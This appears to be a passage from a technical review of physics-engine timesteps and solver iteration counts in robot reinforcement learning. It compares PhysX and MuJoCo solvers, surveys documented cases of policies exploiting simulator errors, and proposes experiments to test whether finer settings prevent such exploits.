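PhysX's Temporal Gauss-Seidel (TGS) solver offers a similar advantage without repeating the whole physics step. It treats each position iteration as a short step in time, so with a 5 ms timestep and four position iterations, each iteration covers 1.25 ms. After each iteration, TGS estimates how far the bodies have moved in that time and updates the constraint errors. PhysX's ordinary solver, Projected Gauss-Seidel (PGS), bases every iteration on the positions at the start of the timestep.

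TGS does not repeat collision detection after each pass. It keeps the original contact directions and any torques supplied by the training code, and it normally adds gravity only once per physics step. The table compares two ways to refine a TGS simulation at a fixed control frequency.

| Part of the simulation | Half the timestep | Twice the position iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Updates to constraint errors | Twice as often | Twice as often |
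| Collision searches | Twice as often | No change |
| Updates to contact directions | Twice as often | No change |
| Torques computed by training code | Twice as often | No change |

Extra position iterations are a sensible first choice for a PhysX user with stretching joints or sinking stacks, because they bring much of the benefit of small timesteps. Missed collisions and unstable external controllers require a smaller timestep, because extra iterations don't help with them.

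NVIDIA's *PhysX Configuration* lists TGS as Isaac Lab's default and recommends it for jointed robots, although PGS can be more forgiving with older, stiff models. *Differences between PGS ad TGS solvers*, a forum post that quotes the PhysX documentation, says TGS converges much better and handles large mass ratios better. It attributes part of the difference in speed to friction, which TGS solves in every iteration and PGS, by default, solves only in the last three position iterations. For the same number of iterations, TGS therefore does more friction work, which matters for grasping and walking.

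NVIDIA's descriptions of TGS differ on energy. The quoted documentation says that TGS minimises the energy added when correcting penetration, to a degree that depends on how well the solver converges. *PxSolverType*, a page of NVIDIA's programming reference, warns that TGS can add more energy when correcting joint and contact errors. Incomplete convergence could explain the difference, so switching to TGS with very few iterations is not a safe way to prevent bodies from popping apart.

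PhysX used to convert any velocity iterations beyond four into position iterations without telling the user. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, newer releases no longer do this, so an old configuration with more than four can behave differently after an upgrade. The page suggests converting the excess to position iterations by hand, using few or no velocity iterations, or trying the PGS solver.

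Users can set iteration counts for individual bodies, but this saves little on a GPU. PhysX groups interacting bodies into *islands* and uses the highest count in each island. On a GPU, it merges the entire scene into one island, according to NVIDIA's documentation. Raising the count for a single gripped object can therefore raise it for every robot in the simulation.

### Why MuJoCo's Newton solver needs few iterations

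MuJoCo's Newton solver changes the comparison because one of its iterations does far more than one Gauss-Seidel pass. The solver looks for the accelerations that minimize a convex function, and these accelerations determine the contact forces. With the default friction model, the function consists of quadratic pieces, one for each combination of active contacts and friction limits.

A Newton step uses the slope and curvature at the current point to move to the minimum of the current piece. If the solution lies in that piece, one iteration reaches it, apart from rounding error. Otherwise, the solver moves into another piece and takes another step. With warm starting, the solver usually begins in the right piece if the robot's contacts haven't changed.

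In the example with two blocks, the solver finds both forces together, so the mass ratio doesn't determine the number of iterations. Le Lidec and colleagues saw the same pattern with a standing quadruped and a standing humanoid. Gauss-Seidel quickly reached moderate accuracy and then levelled off in the harder cases, while the Newton solver reached high accuracy in a few slow iterations. Gauss-Seidel still took less total time when the solvers started from scratch, but warm starting narrowed the gap considerably. *Non-Smooth Newton Methods for Deformable Multi-Body Dynamics* (Macklin, Erleben and colleagues, 2019) describes the same trade-off between fast convergence and slow iterations, and presents a Newton-based solver for GPUs.

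Once the Newton solver has converged, raising its iteration limit has no effect, and spare computation is better used for a smaller timestep or more environments. If the solver regularly stops at its limit, the limit is the first setting to reconsider. Splitting a step into many single-iteration steps, as in *Small Steps*, makes less sense with the Newton solver, because each step would repeat the computationally heavy matrix work when one or two iterations are often enough at the original timestep.

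This advantage shrinks in scenes with many moving bodies, because the matrices grow with the number of degrees of freedom. Jia and colleagues put up to 50 humanoids, each with 27 degrees of freedom, into a single environment. MuJoCo Warp fell to 1.71 frames per second, while their own CPU-based Gauss-Seidel engine ran at 1,015. Training with thousands of separate environments is different because the solver handles a separate, small problem for each one.

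### The grasp test: from 0.03 to 16 ms

The largest timestep an engine can use may matter more than how long the engine takes to compute each step. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) simulated an arm and hand with 35 degrees of freedom. The fingers closed around a capsule, and then the arm swung. For each engine, they looked for the largest timestep at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

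The last column below multiplies that timestep by the number of physics steps per second that each engine reached on the same model.

| Engine | Largest workable timestep | Physics steps per second | Speed relative to real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms | 6,500 | 104 times |
| PhysX | 2 ms | 3,000 | 6 times |
| ODE | 0.25 ms | 6,000 | 1.5 times |
| Bullet | 0.031 ms | 2,900 | 0.09 times |

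The engines' workable timesteps differ by a factor of 512, but their speeds per step by little more than a factor of two. ODE computed each step almost as fast as MuJoCo but needed 64 times as many steps. All the engines held the capsule at a small enough timestep, so the failures came from coarse timesteps rather than an inability to model the grasp.

The ranking is a poor guide to today's engines. Erez and colleagues developed MuJoCo themselves, and they tested CPU versions that are now more than a decade old. PhysX ran without the joint-based robot representation that Isaac Gym later used. The test doubled the timestep from one trial to the next, so each result is accurate only to within a factor of two. It also didn't vary the iteration counts, though doing so might have allowed larger timesteps in some engines.

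The simulators also differed in how they handled the finger joints' damping of 0.005 N m s/rad. MuJoCo applied it implicitly, while the Bullet version applied it explicitly. A fingertip link with an assumed mass of 10 g and length of 25 mm, rotating about its end, has an inertia of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ kg m², so explicit damping is stable only at timesteps below about 0.8 ms. This limit alone could rule out the timesteps at which MuJoCo and PhysX succeeded, but it doesn't explain why Bullet needed steps as short as 0.03 ms.

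The same study tested whether a more sophisticated integrator could replace small timesteps. For a chain with no contacts, a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which evaluates the forces several times per step, was orders of magnitude more accurate than MuJoCo's simpler integrator. With contacts, this advantage disappeared, and both integrators held the capsule at timesteps of up to 16 ms.

Newer tests, such as the one in *Kamino*, also show that engines differ widely in the timesteps they tolerate. Jia and colleagues simulated the four-legged robot Spot standing without control for two seconds at a timestep of 10 ms, and they report less drift in their own engine than in the engines they compared it with. This is a useful check for any engine because a policy can't have caused any sliding or sinking.

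### Problems with very small steps

Reducing the timestep can make overlapping bodies separate more violently. If a solver removes a 1 mm overlap within one step, the bodies separate at 0.2 m/s with a 5 ms timestep and at 1 m/s with a 1 ms timestep. Macklin and colleagues limit this speed in their solver, much as PhysX's depenetration velocity setting does. This limit is worth checking when lowering the timestep to prevent exploitation, especially if robots can start an episode with their feet slightly inside the floor.

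Small steps also reduce artificial damping. Large implicit steps remove energy from the motion, which can make a simulated robot more damped than a real one. In the *Small Steps* tests, hanging cloth kept more of its energy with 40 substeps than with 40 solver iterations. A robot model that seemed well damped at a coarse timestep may therefore need explicit damping at a finer one.

Single precision limits how small a timestep can usefully be. Macklin and colleagues observed that adding a very small movement to a large coordinate may not change the stored number. This can matter when an engine places thousands of environments side by side in one scene, as Isaac Gym does. A square grid of 4,096 environments spaced 2.5 m apart extends 80 m from its centre. At that distance, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 7.6 micrometres apart, so rounding discards any single-step movement smaller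 than about 3.8 micrometres.

| Timestep | Slowest movement that changes a coordinate near 80 m |
|---|---|
| 5 ms | 0.8 mm/s |
| 1 ms | 3.8 mm/s |
| 0.1 ms | 38 mm/s |

These figures assume that the engine adds each step's movement directly to the world coordinate. Storing positions relative to each environment's own origin largely avoids the problem. At 1 m from the origin, the threshold for a 0.1 ms timestep is only about 0.6 mm/s. Rounding is a minor concern with either storage method at the 5 ms timestep used in the walking examples, but at 0.1 ms in a large shared scene, it could make a slowly slipping foot appear still.

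## Testing whether finer settings stop policies exploiting the simulator

Smaller timesteps and extra solver iterations reduce some errors in the simulated physics, but a policy can still earn reward by exploiting a smaller error. If halving the timestep halves the energy a robot gains each time its foot sinks into the floor, the policy may learn to stamp twice as often. To show that a finer setting prevents exploitation, a user has to replay the suspicious behaviour at that setting, then train new policies there to see whether it returns. No published study seems to have run both tests for either the timestep or the iteration count. The closest evidence comes from studies that changed the contact method, repaired a simulator after an exploit, or replayed physics errors that mostly harmed the policy.

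### Replay, then retrain

Suppose a policy trained with a 5 ms timestep makes a robot jump implausibly high. The test has four steps:

1. Measure what the suspected error would produce, such as deep penetration or energy that the motors did not supply.
2. Replay the jump at a finer setting, with the same control step, and measure again.
3. Train several policies from scratch at the finer setting, and the same number at the original one.
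4. Count how many policies in each group show the error, and test both groups in one very fine simulation to see how much of their reward survives.

| Replay at the finer setting | New policies trained there | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The high jump disappears | They jump lower, without the error | The error supplied the extra height |
| The high jump disappears | They jump high again, without the error | The old policy was tuned to its training physics |
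| The high jump disappears | They jump high again, with the error | The finer setting changed the exploit but did not prevent it |
| The high jump remains | They jump high again | The jump is genuine, or its cause is an error that the setting does not affect |

A replay can either repeat the recorded motor commands or let the policy choose new actions. Repeating the commands isolates the physics, because the policy can't react to the finer settings. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) built SimuGuard, which does this exactly by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and applying every recorded command from the first physics step. Loading a saved state from the middle of an episode is less reliable, because PhysX can't restore it exactly once bodies touch. In their tests, runs restored this way drifted from the original by millimetres to centimetres.

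The result also depends on when the setting is changed. SimuGuard can switch a setting 0.1 s before the suspicious event, so everything before the switch matches the recording bit for bit. When Zhou and colleagues instead changed settings from the first step, the outcome changed even in episodes without a physics error. In one task, two failed episodes contained no such error, yet one succeeded with more solver iterations.

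A replay at a 2.5 ms timestep has to apply each command for two steps if the recording holds one command per 5 ms physics step. If the simulator can produce different motion from identical runs, the user also needs several replays at the original setting to measure that variation.

Retraining needs several random seeds because a policy may fail to learn an exploit by chance. If 40% of training runs at the coarse setting produce a policy that uses the exploit, there is a 22% chance that none of three runs will (0.6³), and a 0.6% chance that none of ten will.

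### Why a lower reward on replay is weak evidence

A policy can depend on the details of its training physics without exploiting errors in them. It may learn to brake a leg at the right moment for one simulator's contacts, then stumble in a more accurate simulator. *SKooP* (2026), which trains legged robots in Isaac Gym and then tests them in MuJoCo, gives two examples. The robot followed commands for forward and sideways speed about equally well in both simulators, but followed turning commands less well in MuJoCo. The policy also failed in MuJoCo when the rotor inertia was zero, Isaac Gym's default, but worked at 0.005 kg m², the value used in most of the reported tests. Nothing suggests that the policy had been exploiting an error.

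Testing fine-trained policies at the coarse setting helps to separate the two explanations. If they lose as much reward as coarse-trained policies lose at the fine setting, both groups are probably just tuned to their own physics. If only the coarse-trained policies lose reward, exploitation is more likely but not certain, because fine physics could produce more robust policies for other reasons.

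The timestep can also change the reward itself. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) studied rewards for smoother humanoid walking, including a penalty on joint acceleration. When they retrained in MuJoCo with a timestep of 1/60 s, joint acceleration became nearly five times as large. They attribute this to brief contact forces that the standard setting, with five shorter steps per action, averages out. The same penalty weight would then have a much larger effect in the coarse simulation. A retraining test should therefore compare the size of each reward term for similar motion at both settings. Otherwise, a changed penalty could remove a behaviour and make it look as if the behaviour had depended on the numerical error.

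Of the experiments found, this one comes closest to varying only the timestep during training. It used three runs and measured smoothness, not exploits. Fu and colleagues report that the control frequency stayed the same, but it can't have stayed exactly the same because the standard 15 ms control step is shorter than a single 1/60 s physics step. The control step must have grown to at least 16.7 ms.

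Coarse physics can also lower the reward, as it did for Isaac Lab in Jia and colleagues' walking test. A user who looks only for suspiciously high rewards would miss these cases.

### Exploits that researchers traced to numerical error

The clearest cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best-scoring designs and vary them at random. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects anecdotes from researchers in the field. These algorithms differ from reinforcement learning, but they also favour any behaviour that scores well, even if it is physically impossible.

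Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator at first used Euler integration, which was accurate enough for ordinary motion but accumulated errors during fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. Others, while evolving to jump, found a collision bug that threw them into the air when they touched the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way.

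A policy could keep the twitching exploit at a smaller timestep by making the limb swing faster. If the limb swings like an undamped spring, explicit Euler multiplies its energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the timestep and ω is the limb's angular frequency.

| Timestep | Swing speed ω | Energy gained in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 10 rad/s | 65% |
| 2.5 ms | 10 rad/s | 28% |
| 2.5 ms | 14.1 rad/s | 65% |

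Halving the timestep removes more than half of the gain, but swinging 41% faster restores it. The smaller timestep therefore prevents the exploit only if the motors can't move that fast or if the extra motion loses more reward than it gains. Modern robot simulators use better integrators, so the percentages don't apply to them, but training can still search for faster motions, for which a fixed timestep is effectively coarser.

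Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that used smaller timesteps for robots with more cells, on the assumption that they were less stable. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which the simulator ran with a large timestep. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

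The results became more realistic after the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum robot size and adjusted the timestep calculation to reduce penetration. Because they made all three changes together, the case can't show whether a smaller timestep alone would have been enough.

Some numerical exploits have nothing to do with timesteps or solver iterations, so finer settings would not stop them. In another case in the collection, Robert Feldt evolved a controller for braking aircraft on a carrier deck. The controller created forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

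### Pegs that overlap their holes

*Midas* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) provides the best example of a learned policy that succeeds through penetration. The researchers used the same learning algorithm to train a gripper to push a cylinder into a container, once in Bullet, a widely used physics engine, and once in Midas, their own simulator. Midas prevents overlap by checking each body's path for collisions and applying a repulsive force that grows as two surfaces approach.

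The reward increased with the cylinder's downward speed inside the container, and the policy earned a large bonus for reaching the target depth quickly. The reward did not penalise overlap. The cylinder had a radius of 35 mm and the hole a radius of 40 mm, so the cylinder overlapped the wall if its centre ended more than 5 mm from the centre of the hole.

After about 20 rounds of training, policies in Midas succeeded more than 90% of the time and those in Bullet about 75%. After 30 rounds, Chen and colleagues ran 200 tests of each policy and plotted the final position of every cylinder that reached the target. In Bullet, 95% of these cylinders overlapped the wall, while none did in Midas. The success rate in Bullet therefore greatly overstated how often the policy could insert a solid cylinder.

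Chen and colleagues then widened the cylinder until the gap was only 1 mm. After 20 rounds, the policy succeeded in 85% of tests in Midas but in only 2 of 100 in Bullet. Part of this difference may come from Bullet's collision margin, a layer around each shape in which contact begins. They found that the margin was 1 mm and that they couldn't change it in their version of Bullet. Since the margin was as wide as the gap, Bullet may have treated the hole as almost closed, and a smaller timestep would not have changed that.

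The experiment shows that a policy can succeed by overlapping solid objects and that a different contact method can prevent this. But Midas differs from Bullet in much more than accuracy per step, and Chen and colleagues did not retrain in Bullet with smaller timesteps or more solver iterations. They also did not replay the Bullet policy in Midas, which would have shown how many of its overlapping insertions had a physically possible alternative nearby.

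In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) used Isaac Gym and tried to discourage overlap through learning instead of finer physics. They warn that a policy can exploit inaccurate collisions to gain reward. Their robot had to insert pegs with clearances of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The simulation already ran at 120 physics steps per second, the highest rate they found practical with their computing resources, with two steps per action.

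The method measures the deepest overlap between peg and hole in each episode. It excludes the episode's reward from learning if the overlap exceeds 1 mm, and otherwise reduces the reward as the overlap grows. The policy succeeded in 84.9–87.6% of tests with both rules, but never in more than 40% with only one rule or neither.

To check whether successes were physically plausible, Tang and colleagues also calculated success rates for episodes below several overlap limits, from 0.5 mm to no limit at all. This is a practical way to count the exploit in any insertion task. In their own tests, the ordinary policy succeeded at most 40% of the time even when every overlapping success counted, so overlap evidently didn't make success easy. The two rules improved learning, but the results don't show that they stopped a policy that had been succeeding by exploitation.

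More recent GPU work also uses remedies other than finer settings. *InterPrior* (2026), which trains simulated humans to handle objects in Isaac Gym, keeps a small distance between surfaces to reduce overlap, with the stated aim of avoiding the substantial extra computation of a more accurate solver. A search for cases from 2025 and 2026 found none in which researchers traced a GPU-trained policy's exploit to the timestep or iteration count and then removed it by refining either setting.

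### Cans thrown out of baskets

In the SimuGuard study, more solver iterations did not make contact errors harmless. The study examined finished policies during evaluation, and the errors mostly made them less successful, so the policies were not exploiting the errors for reward. But the errors were violent contact corrections, the kind of event a jumping robot could learn to exploit.

Zhou and colleagues tested policies on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark for two-armed robots that uses PhysX with a 4 ms timestep. In one episode, a policy called LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go. In a single physics step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out and the benchmark recorded a failure.

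Such events were common on five tasks in which the robot places objects into thin-walled containers. Of LingBot-VA's 44 failures on these tasks, 40 contained one. The benchmark's scripted demonstrations failed in the same way, even though the script had the exact position of every object. The events accidentally helped in a few of the policies' episodes. On the can task, 16 successful episodes contained a throw, and the can sometimes landed back in the basket.

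To isolate the physics, Zhou and colleagues removed the robot and placed the can at 300 positions in and around the basket wall. In nearly all of them, the can overlapped the wall by at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and travelled at least 4 cm.

| PhysX settings | Cans thrown | Exit speed | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10 position and 1 velocity iterations | 91% | 8.77 m/s | 155 cm |
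| 32 position and 8 velocity iterations | 90% | 16.78 m/s | 200 cm |
| Can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.86 m/s | 73 cm |
| Depenetration velocity limited to 1 m/s | 65% | 1.36 m/s | 10 cm |
| Depenetration velocity limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s | 3.7 cm |

More than tripling the position iterations left the share of thrown cans almost unchanged but nearly doubled their speed, giving a can 3.7 times as much kinetic energy. If the task had rewarded throwing the can, a policy could have earned more reward from the same simulator error with the extra iterations.

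Extra iterations can't help here because the solver is already working as designed when it separates two overlapping bodies immediately. If the scene uses PhysX's TGS solver, the higher speed may arise because each iteration covers a shorter time. A smaller timestep could have a similar effect, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary the timestep.

In MuJoCo, which removes overlap gradually, only 5% of the cans were thrown at the default contact setting. When Zhou and colleagues shortened the contact's time constant from 20 to 8 ms, the share rose to 42%. A user who lowers MuJoCo's timestep to make contacts stiffer could therefore make throws more common.

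Replays of LingBot-VA's own episodes gave a similar result. Zhou and colleagues replayed the 21 failed can-task episodes that contained a throw, changing one setting 0.1 s before the first throw in each. Limiting the depenetration velocity to 1 m/s turned 18 failures into successes. Using more solver iterations turned 12 into successes, but the can still reached a median peak speed of 11.2 m/s across all the replayed episodes, including successful ones. A changed outcome on replay therefore does not show that the error has gone, and the user has to measure the error itself.

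When new episodes were run with 32 position iterations throughout, LingBot-VA succeeded in 86.7% of attempts at the can task, compared with 74.4% originally. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

### Repairing the collision search

In the episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces whose reported overlap caused the throw were typically about 15 mm apart. PhysX 5.3.1, the version in RoboTwin, finds the distance between two shapes with an algorithm that is meant to discard triangles that are too thin to use. Its threshold doesn't scale with the size of the objects, so it also discards ordinary triangles on small parts, such as a right triangle with two 18 mm sides. The algorithm can then stop early and report a deep overlap where there is a gap.

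PhysX 5.4.0 uses a much smaller threshold. Outside the simulator, this change alone removed all 20 false contacts that Zhou and colleagues tested and kept four real ones. They then made the same change in RoboTwin's copy of PhysX. On the five container tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes instead of 89, and the number of episodes with a throw fell from 12 to zero. On 39 other tasks, its success rate hardly changed.

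Zhou and colleagues ranked five policies in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. The policy that ranked first in the original simulator ranked fourth on the robot. After the repair, the simulated ranking closely followed the real one.

The smaller threshold corrects only false overlaps. In a separate PhysX test, a heavy cube landed on a light one and sank 32 mm into it, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s. Changing the threshold made no difference because that overlap was real. More iterations might have reduced the overlap, because large mass ratios slow the solver's convergence, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

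### Tasks that the depenetration limit made worse

Limiting the depenetration velocity stopped the throws without removing their cause, and it also affected other contacts. Zhou and colleagues ran new episodes with a limit of 1 m/s on every body throughout. The table shows successes with and without the limit for LingBot-VA and a second policy, HyVLA.

| Task | LingBot-VA, without | LingBot-VA, with | HyVLA, without | HyVLA, with |
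|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place can in basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Stack three bowls | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Place bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Place object in basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 10 of 22 |
| Open microwave | 15 of 20 | 10 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
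| Put object in cabinet | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |

Zhou and colleagues ran four more tasks with LingBot-VA, and the number of successes on each changed by at most one. The drop in successes on the object-and-basket task is too large to dismiss as chance, and it happened with both policies. The smaller drops, such as those on the microwave and cabinet tasks, could be chance. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a permanent limit changes the task. Contacts that the policy needs, such as those between gripper and object, may also respond differently when the engine separates bodies more slowly.

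Both policies had learned to work with the original physics, so the losses may again reflect dependence on training conditions. A policy trained with the limit from the start might do better. A much narrower limit caused no such harm. When Zhou and colleagues applied it only to the thrown object, from 0.1 s before the throw to 0.2 s after it, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures that involved a throw became successes. The same brief limit changed no outcomes in 133 episodes without a throw. This method works for correcting a recorded evaluation, but during training nobody knows in advance when a throw will happen.

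### The missing experiment

No experiment found so far varies the timestep or iteration count during training, keeps the control frequency fixed and counts how many policies exploit an error. Such an experiment could use a task where coarse physics is known to offer free reward, such as jumping or tight insertion, and compare five settings:

| Setting | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Coarse baseline | How often policies find the exploit |
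| Half the timestep | Whether more frequent updates prevent it |
| Twice the solver iterations | Whether a more accurate solve prevents it |
| Both changes | Whether the two work better together |
| Baseline with a depenetration limit | Whether a cheaper change does as well |

The count needs a physical definition of the exploit that doesn't depend on reward. For insertion, it could be a success with more than 0.5 mm of overlap. For jumping, it could be unexplained energy:

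unexplained energy = energy gained by the robot − work done by its motors

If a 12 kg robot starts from rest and reaches the top of its jump with 12 J of unexplained energy, the error has raised it by about 10 cm. The measurement should cover the whole jump, because springs and soft contacts can store energy and return it later. Integration adds small errors to every motion, so the threshold should be well above the unexplained energy measured in jumps at a very fine setting.

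Automatic detection still needs human checks. SimuGuard flags objects that move faster after a contact than gravity or the robot could make them move. Human reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can task, but on two other benchmarks, 26% and 30% of the flags they checked were real errors. SimuGuard's recording also adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms to each physics step in RoboTwin, which is acceptable for a few test episodes but far too slow for thousands of training environments.

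Every policy should train for the same number of control steps in the main comparison. A second comparison with equal GPU time would show whether the finer physics is worth the extra computation per step. Some fine-physics runs should also train longer, because policies may just need more time to learn to exploit smaller simulator errors.

The test needs enough seeds to distinguish an effect of the settings from chance. If eight of ten policies trained at coarse settings exploit the error and only two of ten trained at fine settings do, a difference that large would arise about 2% of the time if the settings had no effect. With four of five and one of five, the proportions are the same, but the probability rises to about 21%.

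The experiment wouldn't take much computing time for a simple robot. At the speeds estimated from Jia and colleagues' flat-ground walking test, a run takes about 5 minutes with four physics steps per action and 9 minutes with eight, so ten seeds at each timestep would take about 2.3 hours on one RTX 5070 Ti. Finding a suitable task may be harder, because the experiment can't show that a finer setting prevents exploitation if policies trained at the coarse setting never exploit an error.

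## Timesteps and iteration counts in common use

Simulations of walking robots commonly use a physics timestep of 5 ms, with four physics steps per action. Most of Isaac Gym's hand tasks use 8.3 ms. A simulation of a muscle-driven human body uses 2 ms, and one of a fruit fly uses 0.2 ms. Iteration counts are harder to find than timesteps, and few researchers explain how they chose either.

### Engine defaults

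MuJoCo's default timestep is 2 ms, with limits of 100 solver iterations and 50 line-search iterations. Isaac Gym's default effective timestep is 8.3 ms (1/120 s), with four position iterations and one velocity iteration. Isaac Lab's migration guide uses the same timestep for tasks ported from Isaac Gym.

Individual tasks often depart from these defaults. MuJoCo's default solver iteration limit is 10 to 50 times the limit used in the walking tasks below. Timesteps in Isaac Gym stay closer to the default. Five of the nine tasks in Makoviychuk and colleagues' setup table use exactly 1/120 s.

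The 1/120 s in that table is easy to misapply because its column is headed "Simulation dt", but the value is Isaac Gym's default dt after division into two substeps. A user who enters 1/120 s as dt and leaves substeps at two would get a timestep of 1/240 s.

### Settings for individual tasks

The Isaac Gym values below come from Makoviychuk and colleagues. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) gives the reason for the timestep of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. Al-Hafez and colleagues list the settings of three walking tasks for the Unitree G1 humanoid, and *BiGym 2.0* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same robot for household tasks such as moving plates. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (Wei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) simulates a human body with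 700 muscles. The animal models come from *MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trains them to imitate recorded movements.

Iteration counts are the maximum solver and line-search iterations, in that order. A dash means the source gives no value or reason in the part that states its settings.

| Task | Simulator | Timestep | Physics steps per control step | Iterations | Reason given |
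|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, walking | Isaac Gym | 5 ms | 4 | — | Motor model becomes unstable |
| G1, walking (mjlab 1.6.1) | MuJoCo Warp 3.11.0 | 5 ms | 4 | 10, 20 | — |
| G1, walking (Playground 0.2.0) | MJX 3.11.0 | 5 ms | 4 | 3, 5 | — |
| G1, older task (LocoMuJoCo 1.2.1) | MJX 3.11.0 | — | — | 2, 4 | Tuned for MJX |
| G1, household tasks | MuJoCo 3.8.1 on a CPU | 1 ms | 20 | — | — |
| Ant and simple humanoid, running | Isaac Gym | 8.3 ms | 2 | — | — |
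| Franka arm, stacking cubes | Isaac Gym | 16.7 ms | 1 | — | — |
| Shadow Hand, standard version | Isaac Gym | 8.3 ms | 2 | — | — |
| Shadow Hand, OpenAI version | Isaac Gym | 8.3 ms | 6 | — | — |
| Allegro Hand | Isaac Gym | 8.3 ms | 6 | — | — |
| TriFinger, moving a cube | Isaac Gym | 5 ms | 4 | — | — |
| Human body with 700 muscles | MuJoCo Warp | 2 ms | 10 | — | Stable muscles and contacts |
| Rat | MJX | 2 ms | 5 | 5, 5 | — |
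| Stick insect | MJX | 2 ms | 5 | 6, 6 | — |
| Mouse arm | MJX | 1.25 ms | 2 | 6, 6 | — |
| Fruit fly | MJX | 0.2 ms | 10 | 4, 4 | — |
| Worm | MJX | 10 ms | 10 | 4, 4 | — |

### The 5 ms timestep for walking robots

Rudin and colleagues wanted the longest timestep they could use, because every extra physics step adds computation. Their policy acted 50 times a second, and they found that they needed four physics steps per action, which gives a timestep of 5 ms. The joints of the ANYmal robot contain springs that are hard to model, so a small neural network computed the motor torques from the target joint angles. This network, rather than the physics engine, limited the timestep, because it became unstable with fewer physics steps per action.

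The paper states that the timestep could not be "smaller than" 5 ms, but its argument only works if "smaller" should be "larger". The goal was to run as few physics steps per action as possible, and a smaller timestep would have required more than four. The motor network could also have failed at smaller timesteps, because it was recurrent and its memory advanced once per call, however much simulated time had passed. But that would not explain why the number of steps was not reduced to three or two.

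The 5 ms limit therefore applies to one motor model and is little evidence of how accurately the simulator handles contact between a foot and the ground. Rudin and colleagues also trained the smaller Unitree A1, without the motor network and with lower controller gains. A longer timestep might have worked for that robot, but they don't report testing one.

Later walking tasks also use a 5 ms timestep and four physics steps per action, including the G1 version of Playground's joystick task, mjlab's walking task and the Isaac Lab configuration for the Unitree Go2 mentioned earlier. Zakka and colleagues modelled the joystick task, in which a robot follows speed commands, partly on the task by Rudin and colleagues. Playground computes torques with an ordinary joint controller, so the original reason for the timestep no longer applies there. Developers may have kept the timestep simply because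 it was known to work at 50 actions a second.

A user who changes the timestep in mjlab should also check the simulated motor delay. The framework rounds this delay to whole physics steps, according to the mjlab paper by Zakka and colleagues, so at a 5 ms timestep it can be 5 or 10 ms but not 7 ms. mjlab also supports learned motor models that run outside the physics engine, and these could impose the same kind of limit as ANYmal's network did.

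Solver iteration limits for the G1 vary much more than the timestep. The limit is ten in mjlab, three in Playground and two in LocoMuJoCo's older task. Contacts may explain part of the difference. mjlab's model has 34 collision shapes and allows self-collision, while Playground's lists only five contact pairs. The solver may need more iterations to find the forces when there are more contacts, so Playground's limits could be too low for mjlab's model.

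### The same humanoid at 1 ms

In *BiGym 2.0*, the G1 also acts 50 times a second, but each action covers 20 physics steps of 1 ms. One simulated second takes 1,000 physics steps, compared with 200 in the walking tasks. Gripping plates and cups may need smaller timesteps than walking does, although the paper doesn't give this as a reason.

The training runs are also much shorter, which makes a 1 ms timestep more practical. The two algorithms that learn by interacting with the simulator take 101,000 control steps, or about 2 million physics steps. Playground's walking policy for the G1 trains for at least 200 million control steps, or 800 million physics steps. A 1 ms timestep would raise that to 4 billion physics steps.

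At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured with their environment's three cameras on, 101,000 control steps take about 6 to 8 minutes. The median training run took 1.7 hours with one algorithm and 3.3 hours with the other, so a coarser timestep would save very little time. They ran each environment on a CPU, so their choice of timestep is not a precedent for training with thousands of environments on a GPU.

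### Robot hands and assembly

Makoviychuk and colleagues use two versions of the Shadow Hand task. The policy acts 60 times a second in the first and 20 times a second in the second, to match an earlier OpenAI experiment. The second version runs six physics steps per action, but its timestep is no smaller than the first version's because each action lasts three times as long.

The solver in these tasks also corrects errors more than once per timestep. Isaac Gym uses the TGS solver, which treats each position iteration as a short step in time. If the hand tasks use the default of four position iterations, each iteration covers about 2.1 ms. The collision search runs only once every 8.3 ms, and a fingertip moving at 0.5 m/s travels about 4 mm in that time.

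The coarsest timestep in the table is 16.7 ms, with one physics step per action, for a Franka arm stacking one cube on another. The policy learned the task in under 25 minutes, so even this timestep was good enough for training in simulation. The paper reports successful transfer to real hardware for two other robots, ANYmal and TriFinger, both simulated with a 5 ms timestep and four physics steps per action. Two robots are too few to show that the finer timestep helped, especially as their training also included random variation and noise.

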